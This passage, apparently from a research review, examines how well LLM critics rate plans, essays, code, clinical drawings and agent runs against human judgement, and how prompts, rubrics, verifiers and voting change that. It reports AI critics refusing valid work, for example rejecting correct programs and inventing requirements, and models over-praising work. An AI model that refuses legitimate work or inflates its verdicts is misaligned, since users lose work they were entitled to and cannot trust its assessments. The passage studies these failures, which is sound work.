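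Zhou and colleagues tested one prompt on one model with 50 tasks, and they do not claim that prompting can never work. Their results mostly concern how the model behaved as a customer. They provide little evidence on whether a prompt could make its satisfaction ratings less generous, which is probably easier to test.

### Satisfaction on behalf of residents

Some planning systems use a model to rate plans on behalf of people who have never seen them. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which plots in a neighbourhood should become parks, schools, offices or shops. GPT-3.5 then rates the result as a city resident, a government department and a developer. It chooses one of four levels, from poor to very good, and gives its reasons. The average becomes a satisfaction score between 0 and 1.

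| Neighbourhood in | As it exists | Random land use | Intelli-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Chicago | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Madrid | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The simulated stakeholders rated the real neighbourhoods only slightly above plans that assigned land uses at random. The real neighbourhoods may serve people that badly, but the rating prompt includes a list of planning targets along with the question of whether the proportions of land use meet people's needs. GPT-3.5 had set those targets itself, so a high score may mean little more than that the plan meets them. The score is also part of the reward that trains the planner, so training should raise it somewhat.

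Yong and colleagues support the ratings with a human check on 50 samples. They report a kappa of 0.80 with professors of urban planning and 0.82 with ordinary residents, with exact matches on 84% and 86% of samples. They asked people about their "endorsement of the rationale" behind the model's statements, so the raters apparently saw the model's reasons and said whether they accepted them. This probably explains why the agreement is far higher than people usually reach with each other on subjective ratings.

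The figures also suggest that the raters did not independently choose among the same four levels. A kappa of 0.80 with 84% exact matches implies a chance agreement of 0.20, but with four levels and so few mismatches, chance agreement cannot be below about 0.24. Either the raters used a different scale or the paper used a different form of kappa.

Agreement with the stated reasons does show that the explanations were coherent, suited the role, and contained no mistakes obvious to a professor or a resident. If the model had praised a plan for its hospitals when it had none, people would presumably have objected.

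People who accept a model's reasons for a score might not have given the same score themselves. If the model rates a plan "good" because parks cover 15% of the area, a resident can find that reason sensible and still rate the plan "poor" because it puts an office block opposite her window. Reading the model's answer first also tends to move her own answer closer to it. For an independent test, researchers would show residents only the plan, collect their ratings and then compare them with the model's. Those ratings would still measure what residents think of a description of the plan, which may differ from what they would think of living there.

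Evidence from a different task gives another reason for caution about GPT-3.5 in this role. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) asked models to rate how harmful claims would be to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman or neutrally. No model passed every check, which tested whether the neutral answers fell between the other two, whether answers stayed stable when the model was updated, and whether differences between the groups appeared only where they should.

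All three versions of GPT-3.5 predicted that men and women would differ significantly even over control statements such as "A circle is round". When playing a man, two of those versions differed by about two points in their average rating of claims about Black Americans. GPT-4 made the opposite error on abortion, predicting almost no difference between men and women. A model playing a resident could therefore predict disagreements between groups that do not exist or miss real ones. The rating prompt in *Intelli-Planner* does not describe the resident, so one imagined person represents families, pensioners and shopkeepers.

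### Why the scores come out high

A preference for machine style fits the physics results well. The critics scored plans from all three vendors higher than the human reviewers did, but gave the human plans about the same scores as the reviewers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which GPT-4 gave higher scores to texts with lower perplexity, whose wording is easier for a model to predict. Models trained on similar data probably predict similar wording, which would explain why the preference extends to plans from other vendors' models. Critics don't seem to need to recognise a plan as AI-written to prefer it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mistook a third of the AI-written physics plans for human ones and still scored the AI plans higher on average, though by only half a point (4.24 against 3.72).

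The physics plans differed in structure as well as style. AI-written plans typically had five tidy phases, long lists of tools and a standard step for reducing risk. To reach the rubric's top level, a plan needs coherent phases, precisely specified tools and clearly addressed risks. A critic that applies the rubric literally would therefore give the AI-written plans high marks whatever their prose. The human reviewers often treated the same tidiness as a sign of generic text. To separate the effect of structure from that of style, researchers could rewrite the human plans in the AI template without changing their content, and see whether the critics' scores rise.

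Stylistic differences between human and machine prose cannot explain the novelty results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also worded the reference questions when it reconstructed them from the papers. The critics and the experts more likely differed because of the content of the questions and the way those questions presented a gap.

Chat models may also over-rate because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people may reward praise. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models rated research papers systematically higher than human reviewers did. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, although the prompt had not asked for a decision. The figures were 16 of 50 for a GPT model and 44 of 192 for people, so the rate differed greatly between models.

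A general habit of praise should raise every score, but the critics in the physics study did not over-rate the human plans, and GPT-5.1 slightly under-rated task completion in the customer-service conversations. Agreeableness may well add to over-endorsement in some models, but it can't be the main cause of those two patterns.

The most convincing explanation for the customer-service ratings is that GPT-5.1 had not been through the conversation, and read in seconds what a customer had to type, wait for and repeat. That would distort its judgement of the experience but leave its judgement of the task mostly intact, which is what Zhou and colleagues found. The same lack of experience would matter just as much for the traveller with the bad knee, because a model can read a fourteen-kilometre plan without any physical effort. It does not explain the physics gap, because the human reviewers had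 not carried out those plans either.

No one has directly tested this explanation, although a test would be fairly inexpensive to run. People who had not taken part in the customer-service conversations could read the transcripts and answer the survey. If their ratings were also too high, the error would come from reading about an experience instead of having it, and replacing the critic with a human reader would not remove it.

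## When critics are too harsh, or misuse the scale

Critics can also be too harsh. GPT-5.1 slightly under-rated task completion in the customer-service conversations, and GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid Blocksworld plans when Stechly and colleagues gave the actions misleading names. Some critics score almost everything below the human rating, and some are harsh only compared with another model doing the same job. Others avoid both ends of the scale, so they over-rate bad work and under-rate good work. Most of the evidence comes from essays, research papers, drawings and programs, not plans.

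### Almost every error below the human label

The clearest case of uniformly harsh scoring comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who had critics score 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion. The critics were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. When a critic's score differed from the human label, it was too low 96.9% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the critic.

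On average, Luna scored 1.28 levels too low, DeepSeek 1.16 and Gemini 0.77. Part of this gap arose because Rao and Callison-Burch made the labels by averaging the two ratings and rounding halves up, which raised the labels by 0.23 levels. Against the unrounded averages, the three critics were still 1.04, 0.93 and 0.54 levels too low.

Luna matched the human label exactly only 14.1% of the time, and Gemini 29.8%. Adding one level to every score raised these figures to 46.8% and 59.6%. The two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time, so most of the missing agreement came from the critics placing essays too low on the scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which also reflects how well a critic separates good essays from bad ones, rose to between 0.31 and 0.48, still below the 0.50 for the two raters. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the shift using the same essays they tested it on, which makes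 it look slightly better than it would on new ones.

The critics may have read the rubric more literally than the raters did. On cohesion, where the rubric lists concrete features such as transitional words, all three critics scored only 0.5 to 0.6 levels too low. On grammar, where level 3 means "some errors" and level 5 means native-like command, Luna scored 1.95 levels too low. Raters who had read many learners' essays probably judged "some errors" by what is normal for learners, but the rubric gave critics no instruction to do so. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this explanation but did not test it. Something similar could easily happen with plans. If a rubric reserves the top score for a plan with "no avoidable risk", experienced reviewers may give that score to the best plans they usually see, while a critic takes the wording literally.

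Models were not always too harsh on these essays. Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns probabilities, scored them 0.46 levels too low, but this error disappeared when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the halfway labels down instead of up.

A correction that improves ratings on one set of items can make them worse on another. Rao and Callison-Burch had three LLM critics rate how engaging chat replies were in two collections of conversations, using the same wording for both. Adding a level to the critics' ratings raised their exact agreement with the raters from 23–27% to 72–80% on the first collection, but lowered it from 60–63% to 35–41% on the second. The first collection's raters had given the top level much more often.

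### Strictness that depends on the model

Two critics can rank work about equally well and still disagree about how good it is. *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, from 0 to 1,000. Six of them show the range:

| Critic | Average error against human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
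| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe critics were 219 points apart, but all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores came from online correction platforms that did not identify who marked each essay, so the zero point is uncertain, but this does not affect the gaps between critics. On English essays, the critics' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

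With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays would pass on the human score but fail on Nova Lite's. A new model version can also make the same threshold stricter or more lenient. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A developer who set a threshold with one version and then upgraded could see the acceptance rate drop sharply even though the plans were as good as before.

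Ratings of research papers show a similar pattern. An earlier comparison found that models rated papers higher than human reviewers did, but Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found that this depends on the model. They used 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, split equally between rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers accepted for talks, which the conference calls oral papers. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

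| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini rated rejected papers, posters and oral papers significantly higher than people did. GPT-5.4 and Claude differed significantly from people only on oral papers, which they rated lower. With a threshold of 6, Gemini would pass at least half of the rejected papers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude would each fail at least half. Raising the threshold to 8 would correct for Gemini's high ratings, but GPT-5.4 and Claude would then fail the typical accepted paper.

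The models' harshness on oral papers is weaker evidence than it looks. The conference chose those papers partly for their high reviewer ratings, some of which were probably due to luck. A second group of human reviewers would probably have given lower scores too. The same selection helps explain why human ratings separated posters from oral papers and the models' ratings did not.

The closest evidence to planning comes from *PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about urban-planning maps. Three graduate students in urban planning answered 40 questions, and four critics scored their answers from 0 to 2. GPT-4o mini gave the highest average (1.377), followed by GPT-4o (1.342), Claude Opus 4.7 (1.289) and GPT-5.4 (1.255). The rank correlation between any two critics was above 0.75. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest critic is 6% of the scale,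 much smaller than for the essays, and would matter mainly for answers close to a threshold. GPT-4o's average may be a copying error, because *PlanBench-V* reports the same number for GPT-4o's own answers to the questions. The averages show which critics were stricter than others, but they can't show which were too strict without human scores for the same answers.

### Compression towards the middle

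A critic can have no average error and still be wrong about the plans that matter most. Suppose reviewers rate five plans from 1 to 5, and the critic uses only 2, 3 and 4:

| Plan | Reviewers | Critic | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The errors cancel, so the mean signed error is zero. With a threshold of 4, the critic endorses the same two plans as the reviewers. But a developer who wants only excellent plans and sets the threshold at 5 will get none, and one who discards plans that score 1 will keep plan A. The critic also gives both D and E a 4, so its scores can't be used to choose between them.

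Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found this pattern in a clinical test. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate) to help detect cognitive impairment. The audit used 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92% of the time. But of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4.

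Some errors towards the middle of the scale are unavoidable, because a mistake on a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be too high, and a mistake on one that deserves a 5 can only be too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on such drawings. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, and the trained model did so on 25.6%. This suggests that GPT-5 compresses the scale, but that any imperfect rater would show much of the same pattern.

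They also tried to change the behaviour by prompting. When they showed GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each level, the share of 5s it recognised rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. They then removed the medical language from the prompt to test whether it was making the model cautious. This made the scores worse. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 5% of the drawings that deserved one, and its mean absolute error rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

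Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can give extreme scores but underuses them. This is plausible at the bottom of the scale, where it gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved one and to only two that deserved a 1. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4 and to only 22 that people had scored 5. It seems more likely that the model can't tell those two levels apart, and stretching the scale afterwards would not fix that.

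The other critics had a different problem. Zhang and colleagues treat a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, so a 4 or 5 is a pass:

| Critic | Drawings that deserved a pass but failed | Drawings that deserved to fail but passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 1% |

The paper describes compression in all the models it tested, but in the upper half of the scale GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini were simply severe. They must have been lowering many good drawings to 3 or below, since drawings lowered only from 5 to 4 would still pass.

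Compression, like leniency, is not universal. On the Brazilian essays, critics scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* warns that errors in the human scores would produce the same pattern, since some essays are in the top fifth only because humans scored them too high. It therefore repeated the test on four sets of English essays with two human raters each, using one rater's scores to sort the essays and the other's to measure the critics' errors. All 11 critics compressed the scale on two of the sets. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the critics tended to exaggerate the differences between essays.

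### Simulated users who exaggerate differences

Errors can also cancel when a simulation spreads its results too widely. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the shopping tasks in τ-bench, the benchmark behind the customer-service conversations. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer, and an automatic check, rather than a critic, decided whether each request had succeeded. They then grouped the tasks by success rate and chose three from each group. People did those same tasks with the same agent.

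Testing with simulated customers understated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with the U.S. participants.

Chance may explain part of the first gap. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail all five runs about one time in six, and the hardest group consists of tasks where the agent failed all five. More simulated runs of those tasks would probably have produced some successes. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap. The agent succeeded in 68% of simulated runs across all the shopping tasks, so a group selected for a 60% success rate should, if anything, have done better on a second try.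 But both figures are based on only three tasks.

Most of this error doesn't show in the overall average. The researchers chose equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%, so the average simulated rate was 50% by design. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, which makes the simulation look almost perfect for them, but the average error within these groups of tasks was 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the average error within groups was 20.3 points.

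### Critics that reject correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured wrongful refusals directly. They collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models whether each program met its description. The models could not run the code. A short prompt asked only for yes or no. A long prompt asked for the same verdict and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program. These are the results on MBPP, the largest of their three sets:

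| Critic | Correct programs rejected, short prompt | Correct programs rejected, long prompt | Buggy programs accepted, short prompt | Buggy programs accepted, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.7% | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

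With GPT-4o, the long prompt prevented nearly all of the 19 wrong acceptances but added 267 wrong rejections, about 14 for every bad program it stopped. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) also found that more complex prompts led models to reject more correct code. The long prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so more careful reasoning probably doesn't explain the extra rejections. The request to explain and repair faults may instead suggest to the models that the code has faults.

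Rejecting more work does not always make the accepted work more likely to be correct either. Half of the programs were correct. Under the short prompt, 88% of the programs Llama accepted were correct. Under the long prompt, Llama accepted less than half as many correct programs, yet only 86% of the programs it accepted were correct.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48%, the model claimed a general fault in the logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it claimed a boundary error, such as counting one item too many, and in 12% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

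These rates are far higher than in Valmeekam and colleagues' Blocksworld study, where GPT-4 rejected only one of 55 valid plans. The difference may come from the tasks. Blocksworld has a complete list of rules, while a short description of a program leaves many cases open, and a critic can fill them in with its own requirements. Some rejections may be defensible if a vague description is read strictly. Most travel requests are more like the program descriptions, because travellers rarely spell out everything they will accept. But the programs were short functions, and most of the models are now old, so the percentages may not carry over to plans or current critics.

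### What it costs to refuse a good plan

Most obviously, an overly harsh critic causes needless revision. Suppose a planner writes only good plans, and its critic rejects each one with the same probability that GPT-4o rejected correct programs. With the short prompt, the planner would need about 1.6 drafts on average to get one accepted. With the long prompt, it would need about eight, and there would be a 28% chance that the critic rejected ten in a row.

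The revisions can also make the plan worse. Suppose the critic rejects the traveller's rail itinerary because it has no alternative for rainy days, which she never asked for. The planner adds a museum for each afternoon, which pushes the trip over her €900 budget, and the critic approves the new plan.

If a harsh critic rejects every candidate, the system may fall back on a standard plan or do nothing, even when one of the rejected plans was clearly better. Compression can also make the system miss the best plan, because it gives an outstanding plan and a good one the same score, as with plans D and E.

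Wrongful refusals are also hard to notice, because people rarely carry out a refused plan. Users of Critic B, from the earlier example, would see its 24 wrong endorsements fail but would not see its 24 wrong refusals. They would naturally respond by raising the threshold for endorsement. Fewer endorsed plans would then fail, so the critic's record would improve even if it refused far more good plans than before. That record would give users no reason to lower the threshold again. None of these studies measured how often this happens, but it follows from acting only on plans the critic endorses.

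A modest safeguard is to have people read a random sample of refused plans without seeing the critic's verdict. One in five of the plans that Critic B refused was good, so a sample of 30 would contain about six good plans. Reading plans takes much less work than carrying them out, although it cannot show whether they would have worked.

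## Changing how the critic judges

A developer whose critic accepts too many bad plans can change the prompt, the rubric, the evidence or the number of critics before any plans are scored. Some of these changes help a critic tell good plans from bad ones, but others only make it stricter, so it wrongly accepts fewer bad plans and wrongly rejects more good ones. In the experiments below, critics judged short answers, essays, feedback on programs and completed agent runs, not plans.

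### Asking for a tough critic

The easiest change is to tell the critic to be harsh. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a blog post from the University of Idaho, tried this with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Four models had written explanations in a task about text sentiment, and GPT-OSS rated a sample of 400 cases on nine criteria, each with five levels. Overton then added three lines to the prompt, telling the judge to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", reminding it of this later, and asking it to check at the end that it had been harsh enough.

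| Explanations by | Average, usual prompt | Average, harsh prompt | Change on the eight criteria other than coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 4.55 | 4.39 | −0.12 |
| GPT-OSS | 4.55 | 4.30 | −0.13 |
| Command A | 4.53 | 4.39 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.52 | 4.34 | −0.13 |

Scores fell and spread out more under the harsh prompt, so Overton concludes that the prompt made all the difference. But on eight of the nine criteria taken together, all four models lost almost the same amount and stayed in the same order. Only coherence changed unevenly, falling by 1.23 points for GPT-OSS's own explanations and by 0.39 to 0.53 for the others'. The test had no human scores, so it can't show whether GPT-OSS's explanations really were less coherent.

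If a prompt lowers every score by d, a plan passes a threshold t only if its old score was at least t + d. The developer could get the same verdicts by keeping the old prompt and raising the threshold by d. Over-endorsement falls and under-endorsement rises, but the critic is no better at telling good plans from bad ones. Critic B from the earlier example could be Critic A with a harsher prompt. It wrongly endorses 24 plans instead of 48 and wrongly refuses 24 instead of 8, and the difference between its true and false positive rates is still 0.50.

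If a critic gives nearly everything the top score, a harsh prompt might also separate plans that used to tie, by lowering some scores more than others. In Overton's test, it didn't do this for relevance, where top scores were most common. Relevance averaged 5.00 for all four models under the usual prompt and 4.99 or 5.00 under the harsh one.

### Showing the critic a scored example

A scored example shows the critic what an answer with a given score looks like. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,753 questions, each with one good answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10 and passed a question only if it scored the good answer higher than all three worse ones.

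The prompt showed another question, with an answer and its score, before the answer to be judged. It used a good answer as the example, a bad one, one of each, or an answer from a different category of question. Lail and Markham repeated the test, averaging eight scores per answer.

| Example in the prompt | Passed with one score | Passed with eight scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
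| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score, every kind of example helped a little, but the gains were within the margin of error of about two points. An example from another category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, so the critic probably learned about the scale rather than the subject. With eight scores, the examples no longer helped.

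These results don't show whether examples reduce over-rating or under-rating. If an example made the critic score all four answers one point higher, the same answer would still win. The examples' scores also came from GPT-5.4 itself, so they could make its ratings more consistent but could not bring them closer to people's ratings.

Human-scored examples can change how a critic judges. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 examples of scored clock drawings, which clearly reduced its under-rating at the top of the scale. For plans, a developer could show the critic a few that reviewers had already scored, including some just above and just below the threshold.

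### One rubric or many checks

A prompt can tell a critic what to look for as well as how strict to be. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the prompt for each category of question. For maths, it told the critic to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. These additions raised GPT-5.4's overall result from 71.7% to 74.7%, and its result on maths from 61.2% to 73.2%. The maths sentence seems to have hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose result on maths fell from 75.3% to 68.1% with one score and from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight. Criteria therefore need to be tested on the model that will use them.

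When a critic judges work on several criteria, its developer has to choose between one overall judgement and a separate check for each item. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a critic on work that experts had graded: school essays, two sets of biology tasks, and attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots. Giving the critic a single rubric worked best, cutting the average absolute error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline critics. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria did consistently worse than the simpler methods. Grading against a list of items had no consistent advantage, though it may suit small models and long lists. Absolute error ignores direction, so this result doesn't show whether the single rubric reduced over-rating, under-rating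 or both.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found much the same when four models judged whether a reference supported an answer. An overall rubric was more accurate than splitting the answer into separate claims on two datasets, by 7.25 to 15.5 points on one and 1.75 to 7 points on the other. On a third, splitting was at least as accurate for every model, mainly because the models wrongly endorsed fewer unsupported answers.

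The main argument for checking each criterion separately is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the ratings on the others. For this reason, the LLM critics in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* judged one criterion at a time. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that splitting a task up can make it harder to notice that something is missing from the whole. This is a serious drawback for plans, because a critic that checks the hotel, the trains and the museums one by one may miss that the plan leaves out the visa.

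The two errors also depend on how the developer combines the checks. Suppose a rubric has ten items, and the critic passes an item 95% of the time when the plan meets it and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If a plan must pass all ten, and the critic's mistakes are independent, the critic will refuse 40% of perfect plans (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and accept 19% of plans with one fault (0.30 × 0.95⁹). If a plan only has to pass eight of the ten, the critic will refuse hardly any perfect plans, but it will nearly always accept a plan with one fatal fault and nine good items. A reasonable compromise is to make a few items compulsory, such as the budget and the visa, and cover the rest with one overall rating.

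### A verifier for completed computer tasks

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe the most carefully built critic in this part of the literature. Their Universal Verifier doesn't judge plans. It judges completed runs, in which an agent has clicked and typed its way through a task such as finding a product and putting it in a shopping cart. It receives the request, the list of actions and a screenshot after each action, and works in ten steps:

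1. It writes a rubric from the request alone, before it sees the run.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. It keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots.
5. It decides which conditional criteria apply. If the user wanted organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop had none, only one of the two criteria counts.
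6. It compares the rubric's assumptions with what the screenshots show, and scores the run from the agent's actions alone.
7. It scores the rubric again with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed.
8. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the cart.
9. It decides whether the user got what they wanted.
10. It locates and classifies each failure.

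The result includes two separate judgements. The process score measures how well the agent worked, and is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login page stops an agent that has done everything right, the agent gets full marks for process and a no for outcome. A single score would either overrate the failed result or underrate the agent's work.

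Several of the steps were added because of errors in earlier versions. When one call both wrote and scored the rubric, it tended to produce criteria that the agent had already met, which led to over-endorsement. Other rubrics contained requirements that the user had never stated. One early rubric for a request to find a concert and some songs by the artists required ticket information and web links, so agents that had done the task failed. Overlapping criteria also led to under-endorsement, because an agent could lose points several times for one mistake.

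Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older ones, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on two sets of runs with human labels. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from an outside company labelled 106. These are the results for outcomes:

| Verifier and model | Failed runs accepted, in-house set | Successful runs refused, in-house set | Failed runs accepted, outside set | Successful runs refused, outside set |
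|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

A newer model made both older verifiers stricter, so they accepted fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. This made WebJudge worse overall on the in-house set, where the gap between its true and false positive rates (Youden's J) fell from 0.45 to 0.36. The Universal Verifier had the largest gap on both sets, 0.67 on the in-house set and 0.61 on the outside one, so its design made it better at telling successful runs from failed ones, as well as stricter.

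The outside set is the fairer test because the verifier's main developer had refined the verifier on the in-house runs. The verifier's lead is smaller on the outside set, where WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 reached 0.54. The figures also imply that only about 17 of the 106 outside runs succeeded, so the 31% refusal rate represents about five runs and is very uncertain.

The verifier may be harsher than it appears in the table. The outside annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their minds. The verifier had rejected 62% of the runs they first called successful, but only 35% of those they still called successful afterwards. Of the 34 verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights. For example, one annotator had passed a run in which the agent found a list of maps but never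 gave it to the user. But people also tend to move towards a verdict they have just read, so the true rejection rate is probably between 35% and 62%.

The choice of verifier can greatly change an agent's measured success rate on a benchmark. Fara-7B, a small agent model, had a success rate of 74.6% under WebVoyager's own verifier and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. The first figure is probably too high and the second somewhat too low.

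#### What carries over to plans

The rules about rubrics need no screenshots, so they should work for plans too, although nobody has tested them there:

- The critic writes the rubric from the traveller's request before it sees the itinerary, so the itinerary can't influence the criteria.
- It leaves out anything she didn't ask for or need. Invented requirements also caused some of the wrongful rejections in Jin and Chen's study of programs.
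- It counts each mistake once. If the plan names the wrong station, the walk from that station to the hotel should not lose points as well.
- It checks each claim against a source, such as the timetable, and the source overrides the plan's text.
- It looks separately for unwanted extras, such as a non-refundable upgrade.

A plan has no final screen to inspect, so the outcome judgement becomes a forecast. Keeping two scores still makes sense, one for whether the plan is sound given what anyone could know beforehand and one for how likely the traveller is to get what she wants. A well-made plan that depends on a railway with frequent strikes would score high on the first and low on the second. The error rates in the table don't apply to plans, because much of the verifier's advantage comes from comparing an agent's claims with what appeared on the screen.

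### Asking several critics

Taking a majority vote among several critics can be more accurate than relying on one. If each critic is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three critics is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. If all the critics make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single critic.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far this is from independence. They asked the same model several times which of two answers was better and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With correlation ρ, K votes contain roughly as much information as

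K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five votes at a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth 1.04 votes, and at 0.70 they are worth 1.3.

The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is slightly odd, because a majority of independent votes would be less accurate than a single vote when the judge is right less than half the time. The single-model panels taken together are better evidence. A formula that assumed independent votes missed their accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for one that allowed for correlation. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict, so using critics from several vendors doesn't solve the problem by itself.

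Averaging repeated scores raised GPT-5.4's result in Lail and Markham's test from 71.7% to 81.5%, but most of that gain probably came from breaking ties, which counted as failures. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If most of the ties among single scores were between the good answer and one other, breaking them by coin toss would have raised the single-score result to nearly 82%. Averaging also doesn't correct a critic's tendency to score too high or too low, because the average of eight scores that are too high is also too high.

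Majority voting can worsen critics' bias toward accepting or rejecting plans. If three critics each accept 75% of bad plans and their errors are independent, their majority vote will accept 84% of them. This happens because voting makes a verdict more frequent when each critic already gives it more than half the time.

### Fourteen judges and a veto

Acceptance rates that high do occur. In *Beyond Consensus*, 14 models each wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each then judged all 14 models' feedback as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of it valid, depending on the model.

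Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge could approve nearly everything and still have high overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

The study mainly aimed to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The error is the difference between that estimate and the human figure, and the table gives the largest error for any labelled model.

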